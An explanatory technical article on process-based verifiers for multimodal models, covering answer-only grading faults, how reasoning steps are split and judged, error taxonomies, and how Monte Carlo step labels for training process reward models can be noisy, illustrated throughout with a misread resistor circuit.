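# Process-based verifiers for grading the reasoning of multimodal models

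## Grading a final answer and grading the steps that led to it

A verifier automatically grades an AI model's responses. Most verifiers check only the final answer, but a process-based verifier scores each step that led to it. The difference matters a good deal for multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, because they can go wrong by misreading an image before they calculate anything.

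Given a physics question with a circuit diagram, a multimodal model such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4o usually writes out a series of steps, called its reasoning chain, before its final answer. Whether those steps are right matters to anyone who plans to give the model a different circuit, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of correct steps than it seems.

Suppose a figure shows two resistors, 6 Ω and 3 Ω, in parallel across a 12 V supply, and the question asks for the total current. The combined resistance of two parallel resistors is their product divided by their sum, so it is 18/9 = 2 Ω, and the current is 12/2 = 6 A. Suppose the model misreads both labels as 4 Ω. The same formula gives 16/8 = 2 Ω, and the model answers 6 A. Its formula, arithmetic and final answer are all correct, even though it misread both resistances. The misreading would have led to a wrong answer if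 the question had asked for the current through the 6 Ω resistor alone, which is 2 A, because the model would have calculated 3 A.

### How answer-only grading works

Answer-only grading compares the final answer of a response with a reference answer and ignores the steps. A program first has to find the final answer, which is not trivial when the response is a page long. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of university-level questions with images, uses search patterns that pull numbers and concluding phrases out of the text. If the patterns find no valid answer, the program marks an open question wrong, but it picks an option at random for a multiple-choice question, so a response that never gives an answer is sometimes marked correct.

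Other evaluators tell the model to give its answer in a set format. For its public leaderboard *MMMU Pro* (2026), Vals AI tells each model to end with a line consisting of the word "Answer" and a letter. The company still had to loosen its search pattern because some models added formatting marks to the line.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes programs that then convert the extracted answer to a standard form and compare it with the reference using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. This takes almost no computation and gives the same verdict every time. On the resistor question, such a program matches the extracted "6 A" to the reference "6 A" and awards full marks.

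### Three faults, and what cures each

*BMMR* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced both a question set and a process-based verifier, identifies three faults in this procedure. A model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as with the resistors. It can recall or guess the answer without meaningful reasoning. It can also answer correctly but lose the mark because its wording or notation doesn't match the reference.

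Only the mismatches yield to better answer matching. *TinyV* (2025) collects examples from mathematics that look absurd on the page: the reference has spaces in "f(x) = 2 x" and the response does not, or the reference writes +∞ where the response writes ∞. How much this costs depends heavily on the subject. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. At the bottom of that range the checker throws out nearly two correct answers in three. *General-Reasoner* (2025) gives a similar picture from about 50,000 answers that a Gemini model had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a language model trained for the comparison accepted 78.7%, with the trained model helping most in fields such as physics and engineering, where answers come in many forms. (Gemini's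 own judgment is the yardstick there, so its mistakes are in both figures.)

Answer extraction causes far fewer errors on multiple-choice questions than on questions answered with a formula or a sentence, because a letter is easier to match. When experts examined 150 wrong responses by GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model of 2023, Yue and colleagues attributed only 1% of them to answer extraction.

Having a general-purpose model compare the answers mostly fixes the problem. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), a Korean set of expert-level questions with images, used a Gemini model to decide whether each extracted answer matched the reference. As a check, three people labeled 600 responses. Gemini agreed with the people at rates between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on which model had written the responses, and the people agreed with one another at rates between 0.91 and 0.99, which leaves little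 room for improvement.

A better matcher doesn't solve the resistor case, because it more reliably accepts an answer of 6 A even when the model has misread the circuit. Gupta and Joshi put the precision of rule-based checkers in mathematics at 0.99 or higher, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but a 6 A reached by luck would count as one of those correct answers.

A better matcher can't detect guessing, because a correct guess still matches the answer key. There is good evidence that models gain marks this way. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) reports that language models can answer some MMMU questions without access to the images, either because the question doesn't need its image or because the models exploit patterns among the answer options. In the original tests by Yue and colleagues, GPT-4 working from text alone scored 33.8%, about ten points above random choice, on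 questions that were supposed to require the image.

Question writers can reduce this problem without grading steps. Xi and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones wherever the answer did not depend on the options, which makes a correct guess much less likely. A model can still recall the answer if the question was in its training data.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that its final answer was a guess. In one response that Xi and colleagues print, a model works through a question about a map, rejects all four options, and then writes that it "would have to assume that B is correct for some unknown reason". The reference answer was B and D together, so the response received no credit. Had the reference been B, answer-only grading would have given it full credit. But a step grader can only catch guesses that show in the written steps. If a model remembers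 the answer and writes a sound derivation of it, there is no wrong step to flag, and it is not obvious that a grader should penalize the response.

Nothing replaces checking the steps for finding flawed reasoning, though asking for more answers comes closest. *StructVRM* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, breaks multi-part exam questions into sub-questions and has a trained model score each one separately. It would catch the misread resistors if the circuit question also asked for each branch current, but it would miss them in the question as written because the scoring model's training labels come from models instructed to judge final answers and disregard the reasoning.

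Misreadings of this kind are a realistic concern. Yue and colleagues traced 35% of the 150 wrong GPT-4V responses to errors in perceiving the image, the largest single cause. Their sample contained only wrong answers, though, so it excluded any misreading that happened to end in the right answer.

### Four kinds of grader

The literature uses "verifier" and "reward model" loosely, and much confusion goes away once one asks what goes into a grader and what comes out. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives clean definitions of the two trained kinds. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a question q and a whole response x and returns one number,

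p = ORM(q, x),

the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns a number for that step:

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ).

An ORM does read the reasoning chain, but it is limited by its training labels, which usually record only whether the final answer matched the reference. An ORM that fits those labels perfectly will score the 6 A reached by luck as highly as a 6 A reached by correct reasoning.

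The other two kinds need no numerical score. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) distinguishes PRMs from "critic" models, which are language models used to evaluate a reasoning process. The simplest critic is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that is given instructions but no special training and marks the steps as correct or incorrect. Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o this way. A reference-based grader, like the Gemini model in *KMMMU*, checks only whether an answer agrees with the reference.

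| Grader | What it sees | What it outputs | On the misread resistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | Question and whole response | One score for the response | High score, since 6 A is correct |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Question, earlier steps, current step | One score per step | Low score on the misreading, if it reads the figure correctly |
| Prompted judge | Question, response and instructions, sometimes a reference solution | A verdict on each step, often with a reason | Marks the misreading wrong, under the same condition |
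| Reference-based grader | Final answer and reference answer | Match or no match, sometimes for each sub-question | Match |

If a solution begins with "both resistors are 4 Ω", a grader that receives only text cannot tell whether those values match the figure. It needs either the image or a reference solution (a worked solution accepted as correct) that gives the true values.

Real systems can also combine features from more than one row. BMMR-Verifier, which Xi and colleagues trained on sampled responses to university questions, scores each step as a PRM does, but it also receives a reference solution and judges the final answer.

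The distinction between the two reward models goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022). In its experiments on grade-school problems, the two kinds of feedback gave similar final-answer error, but keeping wrong steps out of correct solutions required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder mathematics with 800,000 human step labels, and the PRM was clearly better than the ORM at selecting solutions with correct answers.

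Those labels were expensive, and later work has tried to do without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution succeeds, and reports that the model also gets better at checking steps. There is some precedent for this in the 2022 experiments, where Uesato and colleagues were mildly surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They warned that this might be specific to their problem set.

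### The question sets: MMMU and BMMR-Eval

Grade-school word problems have no figures and need little specialist knowledge. Researchers use university exams and textbooks to test multimodal models on harder material. Two collections of this material come up repeatedly in work on step grading.

MMMU has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects, from art history to electronics, with images that include circuit diagrams, chemical structures and sheet music. About 94% are multiple choice. Yue and colleagues gave the 900 validation questions to 90 final-year students, three per subject, who could use their textbooks but not the internet. The students scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the main test set.

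That gap has closed. Vals AI runs the four-option form of MMMU-Pro, a revision of MMMU intended to be harder to answer by shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led its table on 1 September 2026 with 90.64%, though the comparison with the students is loose because they answered the original MMMU questions. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the set because scores have saturated. The top ten models are within two and a half points of one another, and Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point. At this level, answer-only grading is of little use for determining which model is better. About nine in ten responses get full marks, and the grades don't distinguish answers reached by sound reasoning from those reached by luck.

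BMMR-Eval, the test portion of the BMMR collection, is larger and harder to answer by guessing. It has 20,458 university-level questions in English and Chinese, with 10,685 multiple-choice questions and 9,773 open-ended or fill-in-the-blank ones. In mid-2025, Xi and colleagues reported scores of 50.15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.06% for OpenAI's o3, both on a representative subset of about 5,400 questions. The best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 38.22% on the full set. These scores are now dated, as Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 40th and o3 44th among the 93 entries in the Vals AI table.

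The scores were strikingly low even then. In May 2025, ByteDance's *StructVRM* measured o3 at 82.9% on MMMU and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 81.7%. Part of the difference arises because Xi and colleagues had a series of models attempt each question 32 times and dropped those the models usually got right, which made the set harder. Grading may account for some of the rest. The headline scores use rule-based extraction, and nearly half the questions have no answer options. Rule-based checkers reject the most correct answers on questions of this kind. It is unclear how many points any one model lost this way.

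Another advantage of BMMR-Eval over MMMU for step grading is that every question comes with a worked reasoning path that can serve as a reference solution. In MMMU, only 2,035 questions (under 18%) come with any explanation, so a grader has to judge the steps for the rest without a reference.

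## Deciding what a step is and when it is correct

Two people can agree on every fact in a reasoning chain and still report different error rates if they divide it into steps differently or disagree about what makes a step correct, especially after an earlier step has gone wrong. Anyone setting up a process-based verifier has to define steps and correctness first, and readers need those definitions to interpret a published error rate.

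### Cutting the chain

Xi and colleagues start a new step at every newline character. This takes almost no computation and always splits the same text the same way, but models use line breaks for layout as well as to separate steps of reasoning. A heading or a formula on its own line therefore counts as one step, and so does a whole paragraph in which the model reads the figure, picks a formula and does the arithmetic.

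A language model can instead split solutions into steps by content. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) told Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to split each solution into a list of steps without changing the text. The model sometimes changed the text anyway, in some cases even the final answer, and people then split those solutions by hand. The resulting test set, ProJudgeBench, has 2,400 solutions to mathematics and science problems, from primary school to competition level. The solutions average 20.8 steps, and the longest has 470.

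In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) labeled steps by having a model finish the solution 16 times from each one, so fewer steps meant less computation. They capped each solution at 12 steps and merged steps evenly when there were more. The solutions in their training data average 5.6 steps of about 23 words each.

Merging steps tends to raise the error rate, because a merged step is wrong if any part of it is wrong. If a chain has 24 steps and two are wrong, the error rate is 8%. Merging the steps into 12 pairs raises it to 17%, unless both mistakes fall in the same pair. The rate varies more in the resistor solution. When the solution is written as three lines (the readings, the combined resistance and the current), one step in three is wrong. If the model gives each formula, substitution and result its own line, the share might fall to one in six. If the model writes everything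 as one paragraph, the only step is wrong.

Published error rates vary about as much. Roughly 10% of the steps in Wang and colleagues' training data are wrong, compared with 21.6% in ProJudgeBench and 28.5% in VisualProcessBench, a human-labeled test set from Wang's team that averages 9.4 steps per solution. None of these teams reports error rates for the same solutions divided into steps in two different ways, so nobody can say how much of the variation comes from the division. It can't explain all of the variation, because the data with the fewest steps per solution has the lowest error rate, and coarser steps should have raised it. The solutions also come from different models working on different problems, and the 10% figure uses a much more lenient definition of a correct step.

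Even one set of solutions can yield two error rates. Ai and colleagues report an average of 6.6 wrong steps per solution, which out of 20.8 steps would be 32%, not 21.6%. They don't explain the difference. The figures would be consistent if the average of 6.6 covered only solutions with at least one mistake, about 1,640 of the 2,400. The 2,400 also seem to include one correct reference solution for each of the 400 problems, which lowers the overall rate.

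### Three meanings of "correct"

Most people would call a step correct if it is true and follows from the steps before it. But a grader may also pass a step because a solver can still reach the right answer from it, or because it agrees with the reference solution. The grades for the three lines of the resistor solution depend on which of these definitions is used.

| Step | True, and follows from earlier steps | Still leads to the right answer | Matches the reference solution |
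|---|---|---|---|
| "Both resistors are 4 Ω" | Wrong | Correct | Wrong: the reference has 6 Ω and 3 Ω |
| "The combined resistance is 16/8 = 2 Ω" | Debatable: valid working on false values | Correct | The result matches, but the working (18/9) does not |
| "The current is 12/2 = 6 A" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If a step is correct whenever it leads to the right answer, every step in this solution is correct, and grading the steps adds nothing to grading the answer alone. Wang and colleagues label their training data this way, with a low threshold: a step counts as correct if at least one of its 16 continuations ends in the right answer. The label also depends on the question, since the same misreading would normally fail if the question were about the current through the 6 Ω resistor alone. Even then, the model that writes the continuations can see the figure, and if it reads the 6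 correctly in just one of its 16 attempts, the misreading is labeled correct.

PRMBench-V, a more recent test set, uses the same idea to select sound solutions. In *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*, Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) remove the last step of a solution, give the rest to three models, and keep the solution only if all three reach the right answer. The resistor solution would very likely be kept, since a combined resistance of 2 Ω and a supply of 12 V leave little doubt about the answer. Human annotators then check the remaining solutions. Their guidelines define a correct step as one with sound logic, reasoning consistent with the final result and no calculation errors. That definition doesn't mention the figure, so an annotator who applied it literally could also accept the misreading.

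Matching steps to a reference solution catches the misreading but can reject correct steps that take a different route. Another solver might divide 12 V by each resistance to get 2 A and 4 A, then add them to get the correct total of 6 A. If the reference uses the combined resistance instead, it contains none of these intermediate steps, even though they are all correct. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a text-only test set, includes 165 correct solutions that reach the same answers by different routes, to test whether graders accept them.

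Human labelers mostly use the reference as an aid. Ai and colleagues gave it to their annotators so that they would understand the problem before judging attempts at it. Xi and colleagues tell annotators to check every step against a trusted reference answer and mark it Correct, Incorrect or Unverifiable. The third mark suits university-level material, where an annotator may be unable to settle a claim. But a response passes only if every step is Correct, so one Unverifiable step fails it. When Xi and colleagues compare their verifier with people, they use only plus and minus labels, so an Unverifiable step has no label of its own.

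The everyday meaning is the right one for judging how well a model reasons. The main argument for the other two meanings is cost, and a study that relies on either should report that choice next to its error rate.

### After the first mistake

Valid working on false values, the debatable cell in the table, is a problem for every labeling guide. One solution is to mark only the first wrong step, which is all that earlier benchmarks required, according to Wang and colleagues. Labelers then don't have to judge later steps, which makes labeling quicker and probably more consistent, but it also discards a lot of information about later mistakes. Ai and colleagues label every step because they found that solutions often contain several mistakes of different kinds in different steps.

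Self-correction is another reason to label every step. Suppose the model writes "both resistors are 4 Ω", then "looking again, they are 6 Ω and 3 Ω", and reasons correctly from there. A grader that stops at the first mistake misses the correction. Wang and colleagues show a model reaching a wrong answer and then fixing it unprompted, and they ask graders to find all the wrong steps partly because newer models do this. Labeling every step still leaves open how to grade the solution as a whole. Xi and colleagues' rule that every step must be correct would fail the corrected solution just as it would an uncorrected one. That seems too harsh, because the final answer relies only on the second reading.

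A guide that covers every step needs a rule for grading valid inferences from false premises. The printed examples from VisualProcessBench suggest that its annotators didn't have a firm one. One question asks for the largest sum of two numbers made from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model picks 54 and 32, which is wrong (52 and 43 give 95), and adds them to get 86. The annotators marked the choice of numbers incorrect and the addition correct. In another example, a model misreads where a curve crosses the axis and then compares those roots with the roots of a second function. The comparison is valid for the roots as read, but the annotators marked it incorrect.

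The resistor solution has one wrong step or as many as three, depending on the rule. Which rule is better depends on what the labels are for. It makes sense to judge each line on the values supplied by earlier lines when the aim is to find where a model goes wrong, but inherited mistakes have to count when the aim is to decide whether a line's result is safe to use. An annotator could record both judgments with one extra mark per step.

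Inherited mistakes may also explain two findings that look contradictory. In ProJudgeBench, the first error tends to come within the first few steps and becomes less likely to appear after that. In VisualProcessBench, the share of wrong steps is lowest in the first three steps and then climbs. Both patterns would arise if mistakes started early and later steps built on them. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the climb to harder problems needing longer solutions.

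Chan and colleagues create wrong solutions by having GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct ones. Changing one step usually means rewriting the steps after it to keep the solution consistent. Their instructions therefore require two lists, one of all the modified steps and one of the steps that contain errors. When they tested models as judges, most could find the inserted mistake but often flagged later steps as well. Chan and colleagues count those extra flags as false alarms, but some may come from judges that treat a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake.

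Some steps contain nothing that could be right or wrong. A solution in VisualProcessBench opens with "Let me help you find the range of the sales numbers", which the annotators marked as neutral, the label for steps that involve no reasoning or add no information. About 10% of the steps in the set are neutral, and Wang and colleagues exclude them when scoring a grader. Otherwise, a grader that approved every step would get credit for them. Excluding them also raises the share of wrong steps from 28.5% to 31.7%. Ai and colleagues have no neutral label, so they would have to mark the same opening line correct or incorrect. Chan and colleagues have an error category for redundant steps, which might well include it.

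(The rest of that solution is a reminder that human labels contain mistakes too. The model subtracts the smallest number in the table, 81, from the largest, 97, and answers 16. That is right, but the annotators marked every one of these steps incorrect, including the definition of a range.)

### Naming the mistake

A list of wrong steps is more useful if it gives the cause of each one. Ai and colleagues define seven types of error, based on mistakes models often make in long solutions. The examples here apply these types to the resistor question.

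| Error type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual interpretation | Misreading shapes, positions or data in a figure | Reading both resistors as 4 Ω |
| Reasoning | Invalid inferences and gaps in the logic | "Both resistors have 12 V across them, so they carry equal currents" |
| Knowledge | Missing or misapplied concepts, formulas or methods | "Resistances in parallel add up" |
| Question understanding | Misreading the conditions or the request | Giving the current through one resistor only |
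| Numerical calculation | Slips in arithmetic | 18/9 = 3 |
| Symbolic calculation | Slips in algebra | Turning V = IR into I = R/V |
| No solution provided | Refusals, repetition, unfinished output | Repeating one line until the output ends |

PRMBench-V has nine error categories. Eight come from Song and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues added the ninth, visual perception. Most categories are named after a quality that a sound solution has, so the error is the lack of that quality.

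| Category | Fault to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | Working out the power as well |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to its start | Getting 2 Ω from a current of 6 A, then 6 A from the 2 Ω |
| Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts established fact | "Current is voltage times resistance" |
| Step consistency | A conflict between steps | Reading 6 Ω and 3 Ω, then calculating with 6 Ω and 4 Ω |
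| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | Adding the resistances, as in a series circuit |
| Confidence invariance | A false claim made with great confidence | "The current is undoubtedly 4 A" |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption | Using the parallel formula without checking the wiring |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered claim that looks right | "The combined resistance is the sum divided by the product" |
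| Visual perception | A misperception of the image | Reading both resistors as 4 Ω |

The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Chan and colleagues use theirs to plant errors, making one version of each solution per category, which gives 8,163 test cases from 907 questions. Deception resistance makes sense as a category for testing a grader, but it hardly describes what went wrong in an ordinary solution, so the seven types are the better starting point for diagnosing errors.

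The most important distinction to keep is between misreading the image, reasoning badly and lacking subject knowledge, because each needs a different remedy. The text alone often doesn't show which error occurred. For example, a model might write "6 + 3 = 9 Ω" for two resistors in parallel because it lacks the rule for parallel resistances, or because it misread the diagram as a series circuit. An annotator can tell which if an earlier line describes the wiring, but otherwise has to guess.

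Misreading a figure is also different from never using it. Xi and colleagues show a response in which the model ignores the function graph supplied with the question, invents its own function and reasons from that. They call this hallucination. Among the seven types, it could be an error of visual interpretation or of question understanding, which includes misapplying the given conditions.

This helps explain why studies disagree about the main cause of failure. In ProJudgeBench, Ai and colleagues found that reasoning errors were the most common type, with knowledge errors more prominent in biology and chemistry. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o classify wrong responses from a pool of 19,000, and lack of domain knowledge was the most common cause. Yue and colleagues found that perception errors were the most common. The studies used different models and questions, but they also counted errors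 differently. Ai and colleagues count steps, so a mistake that spoils five later steps can weigh more than one that spoils none, while the other two teams classify whole responses.

Some error types overlap by definition. Song and colleagues describe circular logic as a form of redundancy, and domain inconsistency and overconfident error as kinds of counterfactual, their term for a claim that contradicts established fact. In their opening example, one step by OpenAI's o1 both contradicts an earlier step and applies an incorrect theory. Chan and colleagues found that models not given a description of the error often flagged the right steps but mistook redundancy for circular logic. In a geometry case from their paper, the judge flags exactly the right three steps but identifies the errors as a contradiction and a domain inconsistency. The planted error was a counterfactual, so the judge got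 the type wrong, even though a domain inconsistency is a counterfactual by Song and colleagues' definitions.

Two researchers who checked 100 of the planted errors in PRMBench-V agreed on 94% of them, but they were judging whether the assigned type fitted, which is easier than choosing one of nine types with no suggestion. The result therefore does not establish that people would agree as often when choosing the types themselves. Evaluators would get more dependable counts by allowing two labels per step and reporting broad groups, such as perception, inference and knowledge, before any finer breakdown.

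## Training a verifier from labelled steps

A process reward model learns from solutions with labelled steps, so it also learns from any mistakes in the labels. People can label the steps, but the largest training sets contain millions of them, so researchers usually infer the labels from final answers instead. This is much cheaper, but it labels as correct some of the flawed reasoning that step grading is supposed to catch.

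### BMMR-Verifier's recipe

Xi and colleagues start with questions that each have images and a reference solution. Several models together generate 32 solutions per question, and a rule-based program marks each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then filter out low-quality samples and rebalance the rest by difficulty, so that neither easy questions (mostly right solutions) nor hard ones (mostly wrong solutions) dominate. They train the verifier on 140,000 question-response pairs.

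In the training text, a "+" or "-" follows every step. The misread resistor solution might appear as "Both resistors are 4 Ω. + The combined resistance is 16/8 = 2 Ω. + The current is 12/2 = 6 A. +". The verifier learns to predict these marks. Write yₜ = 1 if the label after step t is "+" and yₜ = 0 if it is "-", and let pₜ be the probability that the verifier gives to "+". Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

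L = −Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)].

When the label is "+", a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training moves the predictions toward the labels. Xi and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, almost certainly by mistake, since minimizing that version would favor the worst possible predictions. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss with the minus sign. Training BMMR-Verifier takes one pass through its data in batches of 64, or about 2,200 updates.

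To grade a new response, the verifier takes as input the question, the reference solution and the steps so far. The score of the latest step is the probability the verifier assigns to "+" as the next mark.

Xi and colleagues don't make clear where their step labels come from. They write that they assign the tags "given the ground-truth label c", where c is the verdict on the final answer. Taken literally, this means every step gets "+" if the answer is right and "-" if it is wrong. But they also say they follow the method of two earlier papers, which seem to differ. One is Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues describe as sampling continuations to estimate the quality of each step. The other's title describes its models as "outcome-supervised", which suggests labels taken from final answers. The appendix doesn't resolve this. It seems somewhat more likely that they copied the final answer's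 label to every step, because they never give a number of continuations per step. Sampling 16 continuations for each of eight steps would have needed about 18 million continuations for 140,000 responses.

Copied labels can mark correct steps as wrong. If a model reads both resistors correctly, combines them correctly and slips only in the last division, all three steps get "-". This does less harm than it seems to, because similar openings appear in many solutions, some right and some wrong. A verifier fitted to all of them learns the probability that a solution with a given opening ends in the right answer. Sampling continuations from a step estimates the same probability, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Both also give a "+" to the step that misreads the resistors.

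If the earlier tags stay visible during training, a model can predict every tag after the first by copying the previous one, without using the step's content.

The reference solution in the input should help the verifier check the resistor values, since it gives them as 6 Ω and 3 Ω. But if a step with different values is still labelled "+", the loss penalizes the verifier for marking it wrong. Rule-based marking adds errors in the other direction, because it rejects many correct answers outside mathematics. When each step copies the final answer's label, a wrongly rejected answer turns every step of a sound solution into a "-" example. The filtering may remove some of these examples.

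*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model from final answers, assuming that a solution is right only if every step is right. When the answer is wrong, the model learns to identify which step caused the error, so sound steps before it need not be penalised. The paper acknowledges that the assumption fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer.

### VisualPRM400K and labels from continuations

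Wang and colleagues label each step separately. Their training set, VisualPRM400K, starts with four solutions per question from the InternVL2.5 family of open-weight models. The score of a step comes from its 16 continuations:

mc = correct continuations / all continuations.

A step is labeled "+" if its mc is above zero. These labels are called Monte Carlo labels. The set has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, so labeling it took roughly 32 million continuations. It required no human labeling. A larger version, v1.1, has 565,096 solutions and 3.17 million steps.

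The resulting verifier, VisualPRM, has 8 billion parameters. Its training data is formatted as a chat in which the first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later turn adds a step for the model to mark. At grading time, a program puts a placeholder after every step and reads the probability of "+" at each placeholder, which scores the whole solution in a single pass. VisualPRM gets no reference solution, so it has to interpret the image itself.

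A printed example gives a sense of the labels. The question asks for the date in a scanned letter.

| Step | mc | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Announces that some steps will follow | 0.06 | + |
| Plans to look for a date | 0.19 | + |
| "Steps broken down:" | 0.13 | + |
| Finds "11/20" and reads it as November 20 | 0.56 | + |
| "Final answer: 11/20" | 0 | - |

The letter does contain "11/20", so the last label looks wrong. The reference answer probably has a different form, such as "November 20", and the answer checker didn't count the two as a match. This kind of mismatch can affect all 16 continuations at once, so sampling more of them would help little. The opening line makes no claim that could be right or wrong, but it is labelled "+" because a single continuation succeeded.

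### How often the labels are wrong

Let r be the probability that one continuation from a step reaches the right answer. The step gets a "+" unless all 16 continuations fail, so

P(+) = 1 − (1 − r)¹⁶.

The table shows what this means for low values of r, along with two variations on the rule.

| r | At least 1 success in 16 | At least 2 successes in 16 | At least 1 success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
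| 1% | 15% | 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 56% | 19% | 96% |
| 10% | 81% | 49% | over 99% |
| 25% | 99% | 94% | over 99% |

The formula does not account for whether the step is true. If a model recovers from a wrong step one time in twenty, that step gets a "+" more often than not. If a question is so hard that the model succeeds only one time in twenty even from a sound step, that step gets a "-" 44% of the time. Sampling more continuations makes the sound step more likely to get a "+", but it does the same for the wrong step, as the last column shows.

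Multiple-choice questions make this much worse. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so 99% of steps would pass if the continuations guessed. A continuation that instead works faithfully from a misread value may reach a wrong option every time, which pushes r below 25%. The problem is greatest when the misread value leads to an answer that isn't among the options and the model picks one anyway. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, so this rule would find few wrong steps in a training set built from similar material.

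The resistor misreading passes for a different reason. It does lead to 6 A, so r is close to 1, and neither more continuations nor a higher threshold would change its "+" label.

The rule seems to pass many wrong steps. Li and colleagues report that only 3.57% of the steps in v1.1 are labeled "-", and only 7.67% of the solutions contain both kinds of label. In VisualProcessBench, human annotators marked 31.7% of the non-neutral steps as wrong, about nine times the rate in v1.1. The questions and the models that answered them differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but lenient labeling very likely explains part of the gap.

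For a direct measurement of how accurate Monte Carlo labels are, one has to turn to mathematics without images. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels from seven models of the Qwen2.5 family with human labels for the same steps. The labels matched between 61.0% and 66.5% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were no better. The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Self-correction may be part of the reason, since a mistaken step is labelled "+" if the model later notices the mistake and repairs it.

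No comparable error rate exists for VisualPRM400K, because Wang and colleagues checked their finished verifier against human labels but did not check the training labels. The rate could be higher for this dataset, since continuations can also recover from a misreading of the image by rereading it.

### Choosing what the label measures

A label based on mc describes the whole solution so far, so a good step that follows a bad one may get a poor label. Wang and colleagues also tried labels based on the change in mc from one step to the next. They call these advantage labels and the usual ones value labels. A step's advantage label is "+" if mc rises, "=" if it stays the same and "-" if it falls.

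Advantage labels worked much worse than value labels, although they seem closer to what a grader wants to know. On VisualProcessBench, the verifier trained on advantage labels had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores on correct and incorrect steps) of 55.0, against 62.0 for value labels and 50.0 for random guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimates, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. If a step changes nothing and half of all continuations succeed both before and after it, two independent samples of 16 give the same count only 14% of the time, so the step gets an undeserved "+" or "-" the other 86% of the time. In the example of the letter, the heading "Steps broken down:" would get a "-" because mc happened to fall from 0.19 to 0.13.

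A verifier can be trained on every step, or training can stop at the first wrong one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) stops there because the meaning of "correct" may become ambiguous afterward. Wang and colleagues got 61.6 when they stopped and 62.0 when they used every step, a difference too small to show which is better. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trained an ordinary PRM with three different random seeds, and its overall score on the same test set had a standard deviation of 0.41. The seven-point deficit of advantage labels is much larger than that. Training on every step is still the natural choice for a verifier that has to grade solutions with self-corrections.

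Two teams tried to prevent lucky passes by requiring more than one success, and both found that the verifier got worse.

| Rule for "+" | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B | Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mc above 0 | 62.0 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| mc above 1/16 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| mc above 2/16 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| mc above 4/16 | 60.2 | not tested | not tested |
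| No cut-off (mc itself is the target) | not tested | 61.5 | 62.2 |

(Wang and colleagues print the second threshold as 0.625, but its position before 0.125 suggests that they meant 0.0625, or 1/16.)

Li and colleagues suggest that steps with low mc values include both lucky passes and sound steps on hard questions, and that a stricter rule mislabels the sound ones. By the earlier arithmetic, when r is 5%, requiring two successes cuts the pass rate from 56% to 19% for both wrong and sound steps. A verifier trained on the stricter labels learns to mark down difficult material, a serious fault when grading university-level questions. The lenient rule is therefore the best of those tested, but its labels can still be poor.

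The last row of the table is also relevant to BMMR-Verifier. A verifier trained on mc itself learns the probability of a right answer, as does one trained on copied final-answer labels. If Xi and colleagues did copy their labels, they used a kind of target that scored more than three points below the simple cut-off in the closest available comparison. The comparison is imperfect because the verifiers in the table were not given a reference solution.

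### Repairing noisy labels

Among the methods published in 2026, only the one from Xie and colleagues has a measured effect on the labels themselves. They have a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly revises or rejects the step being labeled. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. For example, if a continuation from the misreading "both resistors are 4 Ω" includes "looking again, they are 6 Ω and 3 Ω" and reaches the correct answer of 6 A, it no longer counts in favor of the misreading.

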